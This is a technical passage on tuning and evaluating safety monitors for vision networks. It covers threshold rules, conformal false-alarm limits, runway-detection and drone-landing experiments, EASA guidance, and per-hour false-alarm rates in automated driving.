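ID+T, which includes the target threat in the tuning data, gave the best results overall. Adding the eight other threats made the results worse. Once those eight were included, adding the target threat made no significant difference, probably because its images were such a small part of the data.

A builder who does not know the threat has to choose between ID and ID+O data. ID did better with the geometric mean, and ID+O did better with over-sampled F1. Dang and colleagues compared these two combinations and recommend ID data with the geometric mean. It scored higher when they judged the monitors by geometric mean, and there was no significant difference when they judged them by F1. The higher score is partly because its threshold was tuned for the geometric mean.

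The Mahalanobis example shows how far apart the thresholds can be. The published precision and recall imply that about a quarter of the predictions were wrong, so we can convert the results into approximate counts per 10,000 predictions.

| Tuning data | Measure | Errors caught, of 2,520 | Correct predictions rejected, of 7,480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Over-sampled F1 | 2,450 | 3,370 |
| ID+O | Over-sampled F1 | 2,360 | 2,630 |
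| ID+T | Over-sampled F1 | 2,290 | 2,390 |
| ID | Geometric mean | 2,290 | 2,390 |
| ID+T | Geometric mean | 2,220 | 2,150 |
| ID+O | Geometric mean | 1,540 | 1,170 |

With in-distribution data, choosing the threshold by over-sampled F1 instead of the geometric mean catches 160 more errors but discards 980 more correct predictions. The change is worthwhile only if an error is more than about seven times as harmful as a rejection.

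The two ID+O rows show why generic threats are a poor basis for choosing a threshold. The classifier gets some of these images right even though they look very odd, and gets some ordinary-looking ones wrong, so the scores for right and wrong answers spread out and overlap. Tuning for F1 gives a strict threshold that catches the ordinary-looking errors, while tuning for the geometric mean gives a loose one that keeps the odd-looking correct answers. Dang and colleagues picked this example because the tuning sets gave such different results, so the typical gap is smaller. The counts also combine ordinary and attacked images, so they do not show how many of the lost answers were on ordinary ones.

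### What each rule assumes about costs

The geometric mean gives recall and specificity the same weight, however rare errors are. This can be a serious drawback on ordinary inputs, where the imbalance between correct predictions and errors makes false alarms so numerous. Dang and colleagues count the equal weighting as an advantage because it lets the measure work on unbalanced data.

Suppose a score follows one bell curve for correct predictions and another of equal width for wrong ones, with means 1.45 standard deviations apart. Its AUROC is 0.85, about the same as in the Mahalanobis example. The table shows the results of applying four thresholds to this score on 10,000 ordinary images, of which the classifier gets 9,800 right. As before, *e* is the penalty for a delivered error and *r* is the penalty for a rejection.

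| Threshold | Correct predictions rejected | Errors caught, of 200 | Alarm precision | Better than no monitor if *e* exceeds | Best possible threshold if *e* is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 on balanced data | 3,336 | 170 | 5% | 20.6*r* | 78*r* |
| Best geometric mean | 2,295 | 153 | 6% | 16.0*r* | 50*r* |
| Accept 95% of correct predictions | 490 | 85 | 15% | 6.8*r* | 14*r* |
| Accept 99% of correct predictions | 98 | 38 | 28% | 3.6*r* | 6*r* |

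The 50*r* in the second row follows from the 49-to-1 ratio of right to wrong predictions. Near the threshold that maximizes the geometric mean, catching one more error means rejecting about 49 more correct predictions. Those 50 rejections are worthwhile if an error is 50 times as bad as a rejection. With a 99.5% accurate classifier, an error would have to be 200 times as bad. A builder who tunes for the geometric mean therefore makes a strong, unstated assumption about harm, which becomes more extreme as the classifier improves.

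The third row is a version of the 95% convention that counts only correct predictions. Dang and colleagues compared it with the geometric mean and found that it had lower recall, F1 and g-mean with all four tuning sets, and higher precision and specificity. Its higher specificity is by construction, because it fixes specificity at 95% on the tuning data, while under the geometric mean specificity can fall whenever recall rises enough to compensate. In the hypothetical example, specificity falls to 77%.

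Balanced measures are the wrong ones for a system that mostly receives ordinary images. Dang and colleagues correctly conclude that proper optimisation beats the convention on those measures, but in the table, the 95% rule does less total harm than the geometric mean unless an error is more than about 27 times as bad as a rejection.

### Tuning to a stated objective

A builder can also state the acceptable loss directly. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a software tool for this, with a library of 19 monitors. The builder supplies a network and its ID data, names the kinds of OOD input to detect and sets the minimum share of ID images that the monitor must accept. The tool looks for suitable settings by random search, grid search or gradient descent. It then reports results separately for each kind of OOD data, since a monitor that detects one kind may miss another.

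In one demonstration, the network classified handwritten digits, and the objective was to detect CIFAR-10 pictures while accepting at least 70% of the digits. The next table shows results for four monitors after a random search with this objective. The last column gives results on handwritten Japanese characters, which were not part of the objective.

| Monitor | Digits accepted | CIFAR-10 pictures flagged | Japanese characters flagged |
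|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 71.1% | 99% | 91% |
| ODIN | 83.1% | 2% | 15% |
| Outside-the-Box | 91.0% | 0% | 1% |
| Energy | 96.7% | 17% | 31% |

The Gaussian monitor meets the objective very well, but it also flags 2,890 of every 10,000 ordinary digits, which a floor of 70% allows. ODIN flags 1,690 and detects almost none of the pictures, so a search can satisfy the floor and still return a useless monitor.

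The tuning objective also affects which monitor looks best. The Gaussian monitor beat the energy monitor on noisy and blurry images after the first tuning, but the energy monitor was ahead on both when Azeem and colleagues tuned for the Japanese characters instead.

The floor counts every ID image the monitor accepts, including those the classifier gets wrong, so it limits how many ID images are flagged as OOD but does not directly limit how many correct predictions are rejected. Builders can fix this by writing their own objective in *Monitizer* that counts only correct predictions. For most systems that run continuously, a floor of 99% would be a better starting point than 70%.

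### A calibrated limit on false alarms

A threshold that meets a required minimum on tuning data is not guaranteed to meet it on new data. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), the false-alarm rate for a given threshold is usually unclear until deployment. Conformal calibration provides a limit on that rate before deployment.

The builder sets aside *n* inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that played no part in training the classifier or fitting the monitor. The monitor scores them, and the builder sorts the suspicion scores from smallest to largest. For a limit α on the false-alarm rate, the threshold is the score at position

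*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 1,000 and a limit of 1%, the product is 990.99, so the threshold is the 991st smallest score. The monitor rejects any prediction with a higher one.

This works because, if a new input comes from the same source and the classifier also labels it correctly, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a joint ranking with the calibration scores. It exceeds the 991st smallest calibration score only if it takes one of the top 10 places, which has a probability of 10/1,001, just under 1%. If the threshold were the 990th smallest, the probability would be 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

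The correction matters more when there is little data. With only 20 calibration examples and a 5% limit, the formula sets the threshold at the 20th smallest score. Without the correction, the threshold would be the 19th smallest, which allows a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected version and so describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

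The argument holds for any score distribution and any network, good or bad, as long as the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Calibrating on training images generally violates it, because the classifier has learned from those images and they tend to score as more familiar than new ones. Frames from a single drive are also a poor substitute for independent images, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

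Even when the condition holds, the 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that a real builder has only one. The actual false-alarm rate varies between sets according to a beta distribution, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points in this example, and exceeds 1% for about 46% of them. They propose a higher threshold that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. For 90% confidence, the threshold moves from the 991st smallest score to the 995th, and the average false-alarm rate falls to 0.6%.

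The guarantee covers only correct predictions, so it sets no minimum number of errors caught. *ConformalGuard*, a 2026 study of language-model classifiers, stresses that calibration does not improve how the score ranks predictions. With the hypothetical score above, a 1% limit leaves 162 of 200 errors undetected. A builder can instead limit the share of errors missed, as *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) does for fires, but then nothing limits the false alarms.

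*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a procedure for robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions. It checks each candidate threshold against a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures detected in time. If no threshold passes both tests, the procedure returns none. This seems the best outcome for a weak score, because the builder then knows to improve the score before deploying a monitor. The false-alarm limit applies to a whole run of the robot rather than a single image, which matters wherever alarms accumulate, as they do over a drive.

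### An average limit can hide very uneven false alarms

A monitor that rejects no more than 5% of ordinary inputs overall can still reject more than a third of those in a particular group. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. The paper divides the boxes in BDD100K, a collection of driving images, into eight groups by size and by whether the box touches the edge of the image. With a single threshold set to flag 5% of all in-distribution (ID) boxes, the share flagged ranged from 0.0% in one group to 36.6% in another.

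Small or cut-off objects give different scores from large, complete ones, even when both belong to known classes. Lee and colleagues therefore rank each box only against ID boxes of the same size level and edge contact. Within each group, they use the same conformal formula and correct for the remaining effect of size. This narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.8%. When they grouped by size alone, one group still had a rate of 36.2%.

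The problem was barely visible in AUROC. On BDD100K, the new method raised AUROC only from 94.4% to 96.3%, while it cut the share of OOD boxes accepted at the 95% setting from 38.8% to 19.1%. A builder who saw only the original AUROC of 94.4% would have had little reason to suspect that the monitor flagged some objects seven times as often as the threshold implied.

Lee and colleagues count every detection on an ID image as ID, including wrong ones, so their rates measure OOD false positives. Their reference boxes come from training images, so the formal guarantee may not hold exactly. This may be why the highest rate was 5.8% rather than 5%.

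### When conditions shift

The guarantee no longer holds when new inputs don't resemble the calibration data. Suppose fog raises the suspicion scores of correct predictions by one standard deviation. In the bell-curve example, a threshold properly calibrated in clear weather to reject 1% of correct predictions would reject 9% of them in fog.

The same limitation appears in robotics research. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) states that its conformal guarantee covers only in-distribution data. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks and notes that its limit on false alarms holds only approximately on new tasks.

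One response is to let the threshold adapt during operation. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) does this because seasonal changes in pedestrian numbers break exchangeability. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple rule of this kind:

*q*<sub>t+1</sub> = *q*<sub>t</sub> + η(*a*<sub>t</sub> − α).

Here *q*<sub>t</sub> is the current threshold, *a*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if not, and η sets the speed of adaptation. Each alarm raises the threshold a little, and each step without an alarm lowers it by a much smaller amount. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate settles at α, however the inputs change.

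But the rule controls the overall alarm rate, not the false alarm rate, because the monitor gets no feedback on which alarms were justified. Atarmla proves that a lasting jump of size δ in the scores produces only about δ/η extra alarms in total. With η = 0.01 and a jump of 1, the monitor raises about 100 extra alarms and then returns to its normal rate, even if the cause is a permanent sensor fault. A slow fault is even harder to notice. If the scores rise by 0.00001 per image, the alarm rate increases only from 1% to 1.1%.

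At the highest brightness level in the CIFAR-10 example, the network was wrong on 6,210 of 10,000 images. A threshold that had adapted to a 1% alarm rate would reject only about 100 images, so availability would stay high, but at least 6,110 errors would get through.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that when a detector also updates its model of familiar data, wrongly admitted inputs can make further wrong admissions more likely. Performance can collapse suddenly once the share of OOD inputs passes a critical level. The proposed fix is to require strong evidence, by a standard set in advance, before the detector learns from any input.

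Human labels show which alarms were right. *ASAT* (2025) uses these labels to update both the score and the threshold while keeping the false-positive rate under a set limit. Someone has to do the labelling during operation, and the guarantee on the false-positive rate assumes that conditions stay the same between restarts. The method targets new classes, and extending it to covariate shifts such as noise is left to future work.

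## Runway detection: errors removed and correct detections lost

The break-even rule gives every rejection the same penalty *r* and every delivered error the same penalty *e*, but on a real aircraft both penalties depend on what the aircraft does next. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures that can account for this: safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Dario and colleagues later used simplified versions of these measures to test monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. On the ordinary test images, three monitors together caught about half of the errors and rejected nearly two in five correct results.

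### Safety returns and mission returns

The three measures are based on what happens after a prediction. At every time step, the designer gives the state of the system and its surroundings two scores. The safety reward is low if, for example, a car has hit a pedestrian, and the mission reward measures progress towards the system's goal. Adding up each reward separately over all later steps gives the prediction's safety return *S* and mission return *M*.

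Each return takes different values for the model alone (*S*<sub>0</sub>, *M*<sub>0</sub>), the model with its monitor (*S*<sub>m</sub>, *M*<sub>m</sub>) and a hypothetical model that never errs (*S*<sub>ideal</sub>). Averaging over all the situations the system may meet gives

safety gain = average of (*S*<sub>m</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>),

residual hazard = average of (*S*<sub>ideal</sub> − *S*<sub>m</sub>),

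availability cost = average of (*M*<sub>0</sub> − *M*<sub>m</sub>).

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the average of *S*<sub>ideal</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>, which is the hazard of the model without a monitor. The residual hazard is the part that the monitor fails to remove. The safety gain is negative if the monitor's rejections lead to worse situations than the model's errors would have.

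Nobody can calculate these returns exactly, because that would require a complete model of the system and its environment. In practice, an evaluator estimates them on a labelled data set. The simplest estimate sets the safety return of an image to 0 if the monitor accepts a wrong prediction, and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if the monitor rejects a correct prediction, and to 1 otherwise. For *n* images, the three measures then become

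safety gain = errors rejected / *n*,

residual hazard = errors accepted / *n*,

availability cost = correct predictions rejected / *n*.

The monitor in the ten-thousand-image example caught 120 errors, missed 80 and raised 490 false alarms, so its safety gain is 0.012, its residual hazard 0.008 and its availability cost 0.049. The earlier measures can be calculated from these values. Alarm precision is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the availability cost, and the error rate among accepted predictions is the residual hazard divided by the coverage.

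Like the break-even rule, this estimate treats all errors alike. It also counts the full mission return for a justified rejection, although the system has to use its fallback whether or not the rejection was justified. In the example, the fallback takes over on 6.1% of images, but the availability cost is 4.9%.

### The drone that has to land

One application in the same paper shows that a false alarm can itself be dangerous. When a drone over a city loses track of its position, it has to make an emergency landing. A network labels every pixel of an onboard image as road, building, car, tree, low vegetation, human or background. The drone must avoid roads and buildings, and each permitted category has a hazard score between 0 and 1. The landing software considers circles of a fixed size that contain no road or building pixels and chooses the one with the lowest total hazard.

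To save time, the network processes a reduced version of the image. The monitor then relabels small patches around the candidate circles at full resolution and rejects any circle in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no circle is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

Guerin and colleagues tested this monitor on 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each (420 images in total), with changes such as fog and motion blur. They first judged each candidate circle separately and got a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. These add up to 1, so they are evidently shares of the unsafe candidates. When they then compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor, the safety gain fell to 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

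The second evaluation scores a landing place 0 if it includes any forbidden ground, and otherwise

κ + (1 − κ)(1 − *h*),

where *h* is the average hazard of its pixels and κ sets the gap between a forbidden place and a merely poor one. Take κ = 0.5 and suppose that the drone's first choice is a lawn with a hazard of 0.1, which scores 0.95. If the monitor wrongly rejects the lawn and there is another just like it, the false alarm does no harm. If the next candidate is a group of trees with a hazard of 0.6, the score drops to 0.70, a safety gain of −0.25. If there are no more candidates and the parachute brings the drone down on a road, the safety gain is −0.95. That loss is as large as the benefit of rejecting a road in favour of the same lawn.

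The per-image formulas cannot account for this, because in them a false alarm lowers only the mission return. For the drone, there was no availability cost to calculate, since the only purpose of an emergency landing is to keep people safe. The first evaluation therefore ignored false alarms, which is why it was much more favourable.

An aircraft approaching a runway is usually better off than this drone because it can go around and try again. The runway experiment uses the per-image formulas and does not model what the aircraft does after a rejection, so its availability cost counts lost results without measuring their consequences.

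### Position, image statistics and internal features

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, on LARD, a collection of runway images as seen from an approaching aircraft. The training images come from Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept the 7,868 of these 12,212 images that met the conditions they had defined for the system. They set aside some runways for validation, which left 6,410 images of just 22 runways for training. The ordinary test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image.

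The detector draws a box around the runway. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover. An image counts as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws an incorrect box. Most studies use a 50% threshold, so some of the errors here are boxes in roughly the right place.

The position monitor checks whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain by comparing six numbers, taken from the aircraft's position and attitude, with fixed ranges. It does not use the image; satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply the position and attitude. For instance, the aircraft has to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its track, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. The written domain also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but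 the monitor cannot check the weather because LARD has no weather records.

The image-statistics monitor checks for OOD images by measuring each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. For each measure, the researchers fitted a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit) to the training images' values and marked off the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values lies in a marked-off region.

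The feature monitor is a box monitor on the layer just before YOLO's output, fitted only to correct detections. Dario and colleagues call it an OMS monitor because it examines what the network has computed. They reserve the term "OOD monitoring" for methods that examine only the input, since an unusual internal value could come from an unfamiliar image or a mistake by the network. By that definition, most published OOD detectors are OMS monitors.

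The three monitors run in series, with the position and image-statistics monitors before the detector and the feature monitor after it. The system uses a result only if all three accept it.

### Half the errors, and almost the same error rate

The table gives the published results for ordinary images as percentages of all 2,212. The last two columns follow from the first three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarm precision | Error rate among accepted images |
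|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | | 20.2 |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.9 |
| Features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 37.7 | 18.1 |
| Position and image statistics | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| Position and features | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| Image statistics and features | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
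| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 23.8 | 17.7 |

The detector makes about 447 errors. Together, the three monitors catch about 215 of them and miss about 232, but they also reject about 688 correct results.

Residual hazard drops from 20.2% to 10.5%, mostly because the system now uses only 59.2% of the images, and an unused image cannot contribute an error. Among the images it does use, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Discarding the same number of images at random would have reduced residual hazard to 12.0%.

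The image-statistics monitor did barely better than chance. Rejecting images at random would give an alarm precision equal to the detector's error rate, here 20.2%, and this monitor reached 21.5%. It caught about five more errors than it would have by rejecting the same number of images at random, a difference that could easily be luck. Images of the same runway also resemble each other, so the 2,212 images provide less evidence than 2,212 independent images would.

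The monitor also rejected far more ordinary images than its design would suggest. If the researchers cut off 1% at each end of all four statistics and the fitted curves match the data, at most 8% of the training images could fall outside the limits. The monitor rejected 19.1% of the test set. The most likely reason is that 22 runways are too few to represent the landscapes around 79 others. The detector seems to work quite well on the new landscapes, since it was wrong on 21.5% of the images the monitor rejected and 19.9% of those the monitor accepted.

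The position monitor was not much better at finding errors. The detector was wrong on 22.4% of images from outside the permitted approach and 19.6% of those from inside, although it had trained only on images from inside. Precaution can still justify rejecting the images from outside, so it may be fairer to count only the images that pass the position monitor as ordinary operation. On those images, the other two monitors caught 33% of the errors, rejected 24% of the correct results and reduced the error rate from 19.6% to 17.7%.

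Only the feature monitor clearly does better than chance. It rejects 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the right ones. Even so, it raises five false alarms for every three errors it catches.

### False alarms from combining monitors

The three monitors' individual safety gains add up to 12.7%, and together they achieve 9.7%. Dario and colleagues regard this as nearly the full sum and conclude that the three types complement each other. Their data only weakly support this, because unrelated monitors mostly catch different errors even if they reject images at random. Two random monitors that independently rejected 20.5% and 19.1% of images would together catch errors on 7.2% of images and lose correct results on 28.5%. The position and image-statistics monitors, which reject the same shares, caught errors on 7.4% and lost correct results on 27.5%.

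False alarms accumulate in the same way, because a correct result has to get past every monitor. If *k* monitors work independently and each rejects a share *a* of the correct results, the system loses

1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>

of them. With *a* = 5%, three monitors lose 14% and ten lose 40%. A builder who sets each threshold separately, as the conventions for thresholds encourage, can end up with a system that rejects far more than anyone intended.

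Adding the image-statistics monitor to the other two catches errors on another 2.3% of images but loses correct results on another 10.8%. The added rejections have a precision of 17.6%, which equals the error rate among the images the other two monitors had accepted, so rejecting those images at random would have achieved the same precision. When the feature monitor is added last instead, its extra rejections have a precision of 39%.

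Under the break-even rule, the feature monitor alone is worth using if an error is more than 2.7 times as bad as a rejection, and all three monitors together are worth using if it is more than 4.2 times as bad. But the detector is wrong on a fifth of the images, so simply rejecting every image does less total harm than using all three monitors once an error is more than 5.6 times as bad as a rejection. Between 4.2 and 5.6, either the feature monitor alone or the feature and position monitors together do less harm than all three. On the published figures, the full set is not the best choice at any ratio.

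An error that could mislead an aircraft during landing is surely more than 5.6 times as bad as a rejected image, which would mean that nobody should use this detector. That conclusion should not be extended to landing systems in general, because the experiment used a very small network, a strict definition of an error and simple monitors, and was meant to illustrate a classification of monitors. But it does show that a monitor can do little for a detector that is not accurate enough to begin with.

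### Blur, fog and noise

Dario and colleagues also applied five corruptions to the test images: brightening, defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog and random noise. Each corruption had three severity levels, which made 15 conditions of 2,212 images. The corruptions do not change the aircraft's position, so this experiment did not use the position monitor. The next table shows some results for the image-statistics monitor, again as percentages of all images in each condition.

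| Condition | Error rate without monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 60.0 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 5.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 80.6 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| Noise, mild | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 0.2 |
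| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 0.0 |

Residual hazard is zero, to three decimal places, in six of the 15 conditions. The monitor rejects every image in five of these and 99.8% of images in the other. Rejecting every image guarantees zero residual hazard, even if the monitor cannot tell errors from correct results. Under medium defocus blur, for example, it rejects the whole test set, which consists of 42.1% errors and 57.9% correct results.

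In the other nine conditions, the monitor again failed to separate right results from wrong ones. Its alarm precision was below the detector's error rate in six of them, usually by a small margin. The worst case was medium frosted-glass blur, where the monitor rejected 16% of the wrong results and 22% of the right ones.

Four simple statistics may not be able to separate individual results, but they are useful for recognising that a whole condition is abnormal. Rejecting everything makes sense under strong noise, when the detector is wrong four times out of five. It is more doubtful in strong fog, where the detector still finds the runway in 71% of images and the monitor discards 94% of these correct results. By the break-even rule, this is justified if an error is more than 3.4 times as bad as a rejection.

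The researchers accept such losses because abnormal conditions are relatively rare, but if they are rare, nearly all the false alarms are on ordinary images. If 100 of 10,000 images have medium defocus blur and the rest are like the ordinary test set, the image-statistics monitor rejects 58 correct results on the blurred images and 1,485 on the others.

A looser threshold might let the monitor accept many of the ordinary images it rejected and still catch severe blur and noise. The monitor rejected every image under several corruptions, which suggests that many corrupted images were well beyond its limits. The experiment's code is public, so a looser threshold would be easy to test.

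The feature monitor raised fewer false alarms on most corrupted images but missed most of the errors. Under strong noise, it rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the wrong ones. Corruption disturbs the network's internal features as well as its output. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the feature monitor.

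Another possible explanation is that the feature monitor examines the boxes the detector draws. If noise makes the detector draw no box at all, there may be nothing to examine. Empty results seem to be common even on ordinary images. The published precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply about 22 missed runways and 12 false boxes per 100 images, so the detector must have returned no box on at least 10 of them. (A recall of 0.781 does not quite fit an error rate of 20.2% either, because each image has one runway and every miss counts as an error. The two figures probably come from slightly different settings.)

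If about half of the errors are empty results, the residual hazard is harder to interpret, because the per-image formulas count an empty result and a box in the wrong place as the same hazard. A landing system can detect that it has received no runway position and respond without any monitor. A box in the wrong place is more dangerous because nothing in the result shows that it is wrong.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for use in safety-critical systems. They describe this loss of availability as a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

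### Checking whether the network has found a runway

A month later, in May 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* presented a more elaborate way to monitor internal features. The method counts an input as in scope if the network has found the features it needs, even if the network's answer is wrong. The network is a vision transformer that locates four points on a runway, which other software can use to work out the aircraft's position. It divides each image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers.

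These numbers are hard to interpret individually, so the Stanford researchers looked for 512 recurring patterns and expressed each patch as a mixture of at most eight of them. The images came from two simulators and two sources of satellite imagery. The researchers reasoned that a pattern occurring about equally often in all four sources probably reflects the runway itself, such as its edges or markings, while one concentrated in one or two sources reflects the style of the picture. They ranked the patterns by how evenly they occurred across the sources and labelled the more even half "content" and the rest "style". The network's final stage placed about 82% of its weight on content. The method could still mislabel a feature that all four sources share, such as clear skies, as content.

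The monitor estimates the probability that an image is in scope as

*p* = σ(*b* + Σ β<sub>j</sub>*a*<sub>j</sub>),

where *a*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if pattern *j* is present and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The constant *b* cannot be positive and the weights β<sub>j</sub> cannot be negative. An image therefore starts out as out of scope, and each pattern that is present can only count in its favour. In one version the fitted monitor used just 34 of the 512 patterns, most of them content.

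The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96 at separating crops that contained the runway from crops of the same images that did not. The paper gives no threshold and no rejection rate for valid runway images. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 5% of valid images would catch about 80% of the crops without a runway, and one that rejected 1% would catch about 56%. The real scores may well be distributed differently.

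The test was also easier than detecting errors. An image without a runway has no correct answer, so rejecting it loses no correct detections. Errors are harder to catch when the runway is visible and the network places the points slightly wrong. According to the paper, errors of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along its track. The network's median error on the test set was 1.9 pixels, so nearly half of the images probably had errors above two. The monitor learned to treat all of those images as in scope. It may be useful for detecting that the runway is out of view, but nobody has yet shown that it can catch an inaccurate position.

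### European guidance on monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has set out what it expects of monitoring in a concept paper on machine learning. Issue 02, from 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It asks applicants to design a system with the ability to

- indicate how much confidence its output deserves, based on measurement or on an estimate of uncertainty;
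- monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution;
- monitor whether its outputs are within the specified performance limits;
- monitor whether the confidence in those outputs is at the specified level.

None of these objectives sets a limit on false alarms. In the runway experiment, the position monitor checks the range of some inputs and the image-statistics monitor checks their distribution, so together they address much of the second objective. But they also reject about 34% of the detector's correct results on ordinary images, and they select errors hardly better than chance. An applicant could therefore make progress towards the objective with monitors that barely improve accuracy and greatly reduce availability.

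The concept paper is not binding, and EASA is still developing the rules that will follow it. The agency has released for comment a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to more advanced automation and further AI techniques. It has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. Both were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities.

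One provision in Issue 02 could help with false alarms. EASA asks applicants to make sure that the system records what its monitors report, with enough data to reconstruct individual deviations and follow trends. The records would show how often a monitor rejects results in normal service. To tell which rejections were false alarms, engineers also need the correct answers, which are unusually easy to obtain for landings. They know where the runway is, and if they have an accurate record of the aircraft's position and attitude, they can calculate where the runway should have appeared in each image.

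## Automated driving: false alarms over time and rejections that are themselves unsafe

Dario and colleagues judged their runway monitors one image at a time. A car's cameras produce images for as long as the car is moving, so a false-alarm rate that looks low per image can mean hundreds of false alarms an hour. A false alarm can also make the car brake hard with another car close behind or, in one published design, keep it from braking for a pedestrian it has correctly detected.

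### From a rate per frame to a rate per hour

A camera running at 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. If the perception model is nearly always right and the monitor rejects 1% of its correct predictions, the car gets about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. At the 5% rate common in OOD research, it would get about 1,800. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), which tests plausibility checks on a car's list of detected objects, calls a false-alarm rate below 0.5% negligibly low. Applied to every frame, that rate would still allow up to 180 false alarms an hour.

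A simple remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. At 36,000 frames an hour, that would give 0.036 unnecessary reactions an hour, or about one every 28 hours.

But Koutsoukos points out in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that successive frames are not independent. A low sun that triggers one alarm will probably trigger the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 1%, but after each false alarm there is a 90% chance of another in the next frame. The 360 false alarms an hour then come in about 36 runs, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. The filter lets through about 29 runs an hour, roughly 800 times as many as the independent calculation suggests.

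*LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for risky driving situations during 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. Without a filter, the monitor wrongly flagged 8.29% of frames. A hysteresis filter, which typically requires stronger evidence to start an alarm than to continue one, reduced this to 0.98%. At 10 frames a second, this reduces false flags from about 2,980 an hour to about 350.

Because false alarms come in runs, the number of separate events reflects what a driver would experience better than the number of flagged frames. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts events, and compares monitors at 0.5, 1 and 2 false-alarm events a minute. Even the lowest rate is 30 an hour. The validation data contain only 50 minutes of driving, too little to measure a rate such as one an hour. If a monitor raised no false alarms in that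 time, its true rate could still be as high as 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence and assuming independent events.

Filtering also delays justified alarms. If the filter requires three alarms in a row, the earliest reaction comes 0.2 seconds after the first alarm, but the average delay is longer because the monitor may miss a frame and restart the count. If it detects a persistent error in 60% of frames, independently each time, the first alarm comes after 1.7 frames on average and the first run of three after 9.1. A car at 70 km/h travels 14 metres in the extra 0.74 seconds.

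### Alarms that accumulate evidence

The three-in-a-row rule gives a slightly odd frame the same weight as an extremely odd one. Koutsoukos instead converts each suspicion score into a p-value, the share of calibration inputs that score at least as high, and combines the p-values into a running measure of evidence. For a fixed ε between 0 and 1, this measure is

*M* = ε*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>ε−1</sup> × ε*p*<sub>2</sub><sup>ε−1</sup> × … × ε*p*<sub>n</sub><sup>ε−1</sup>.

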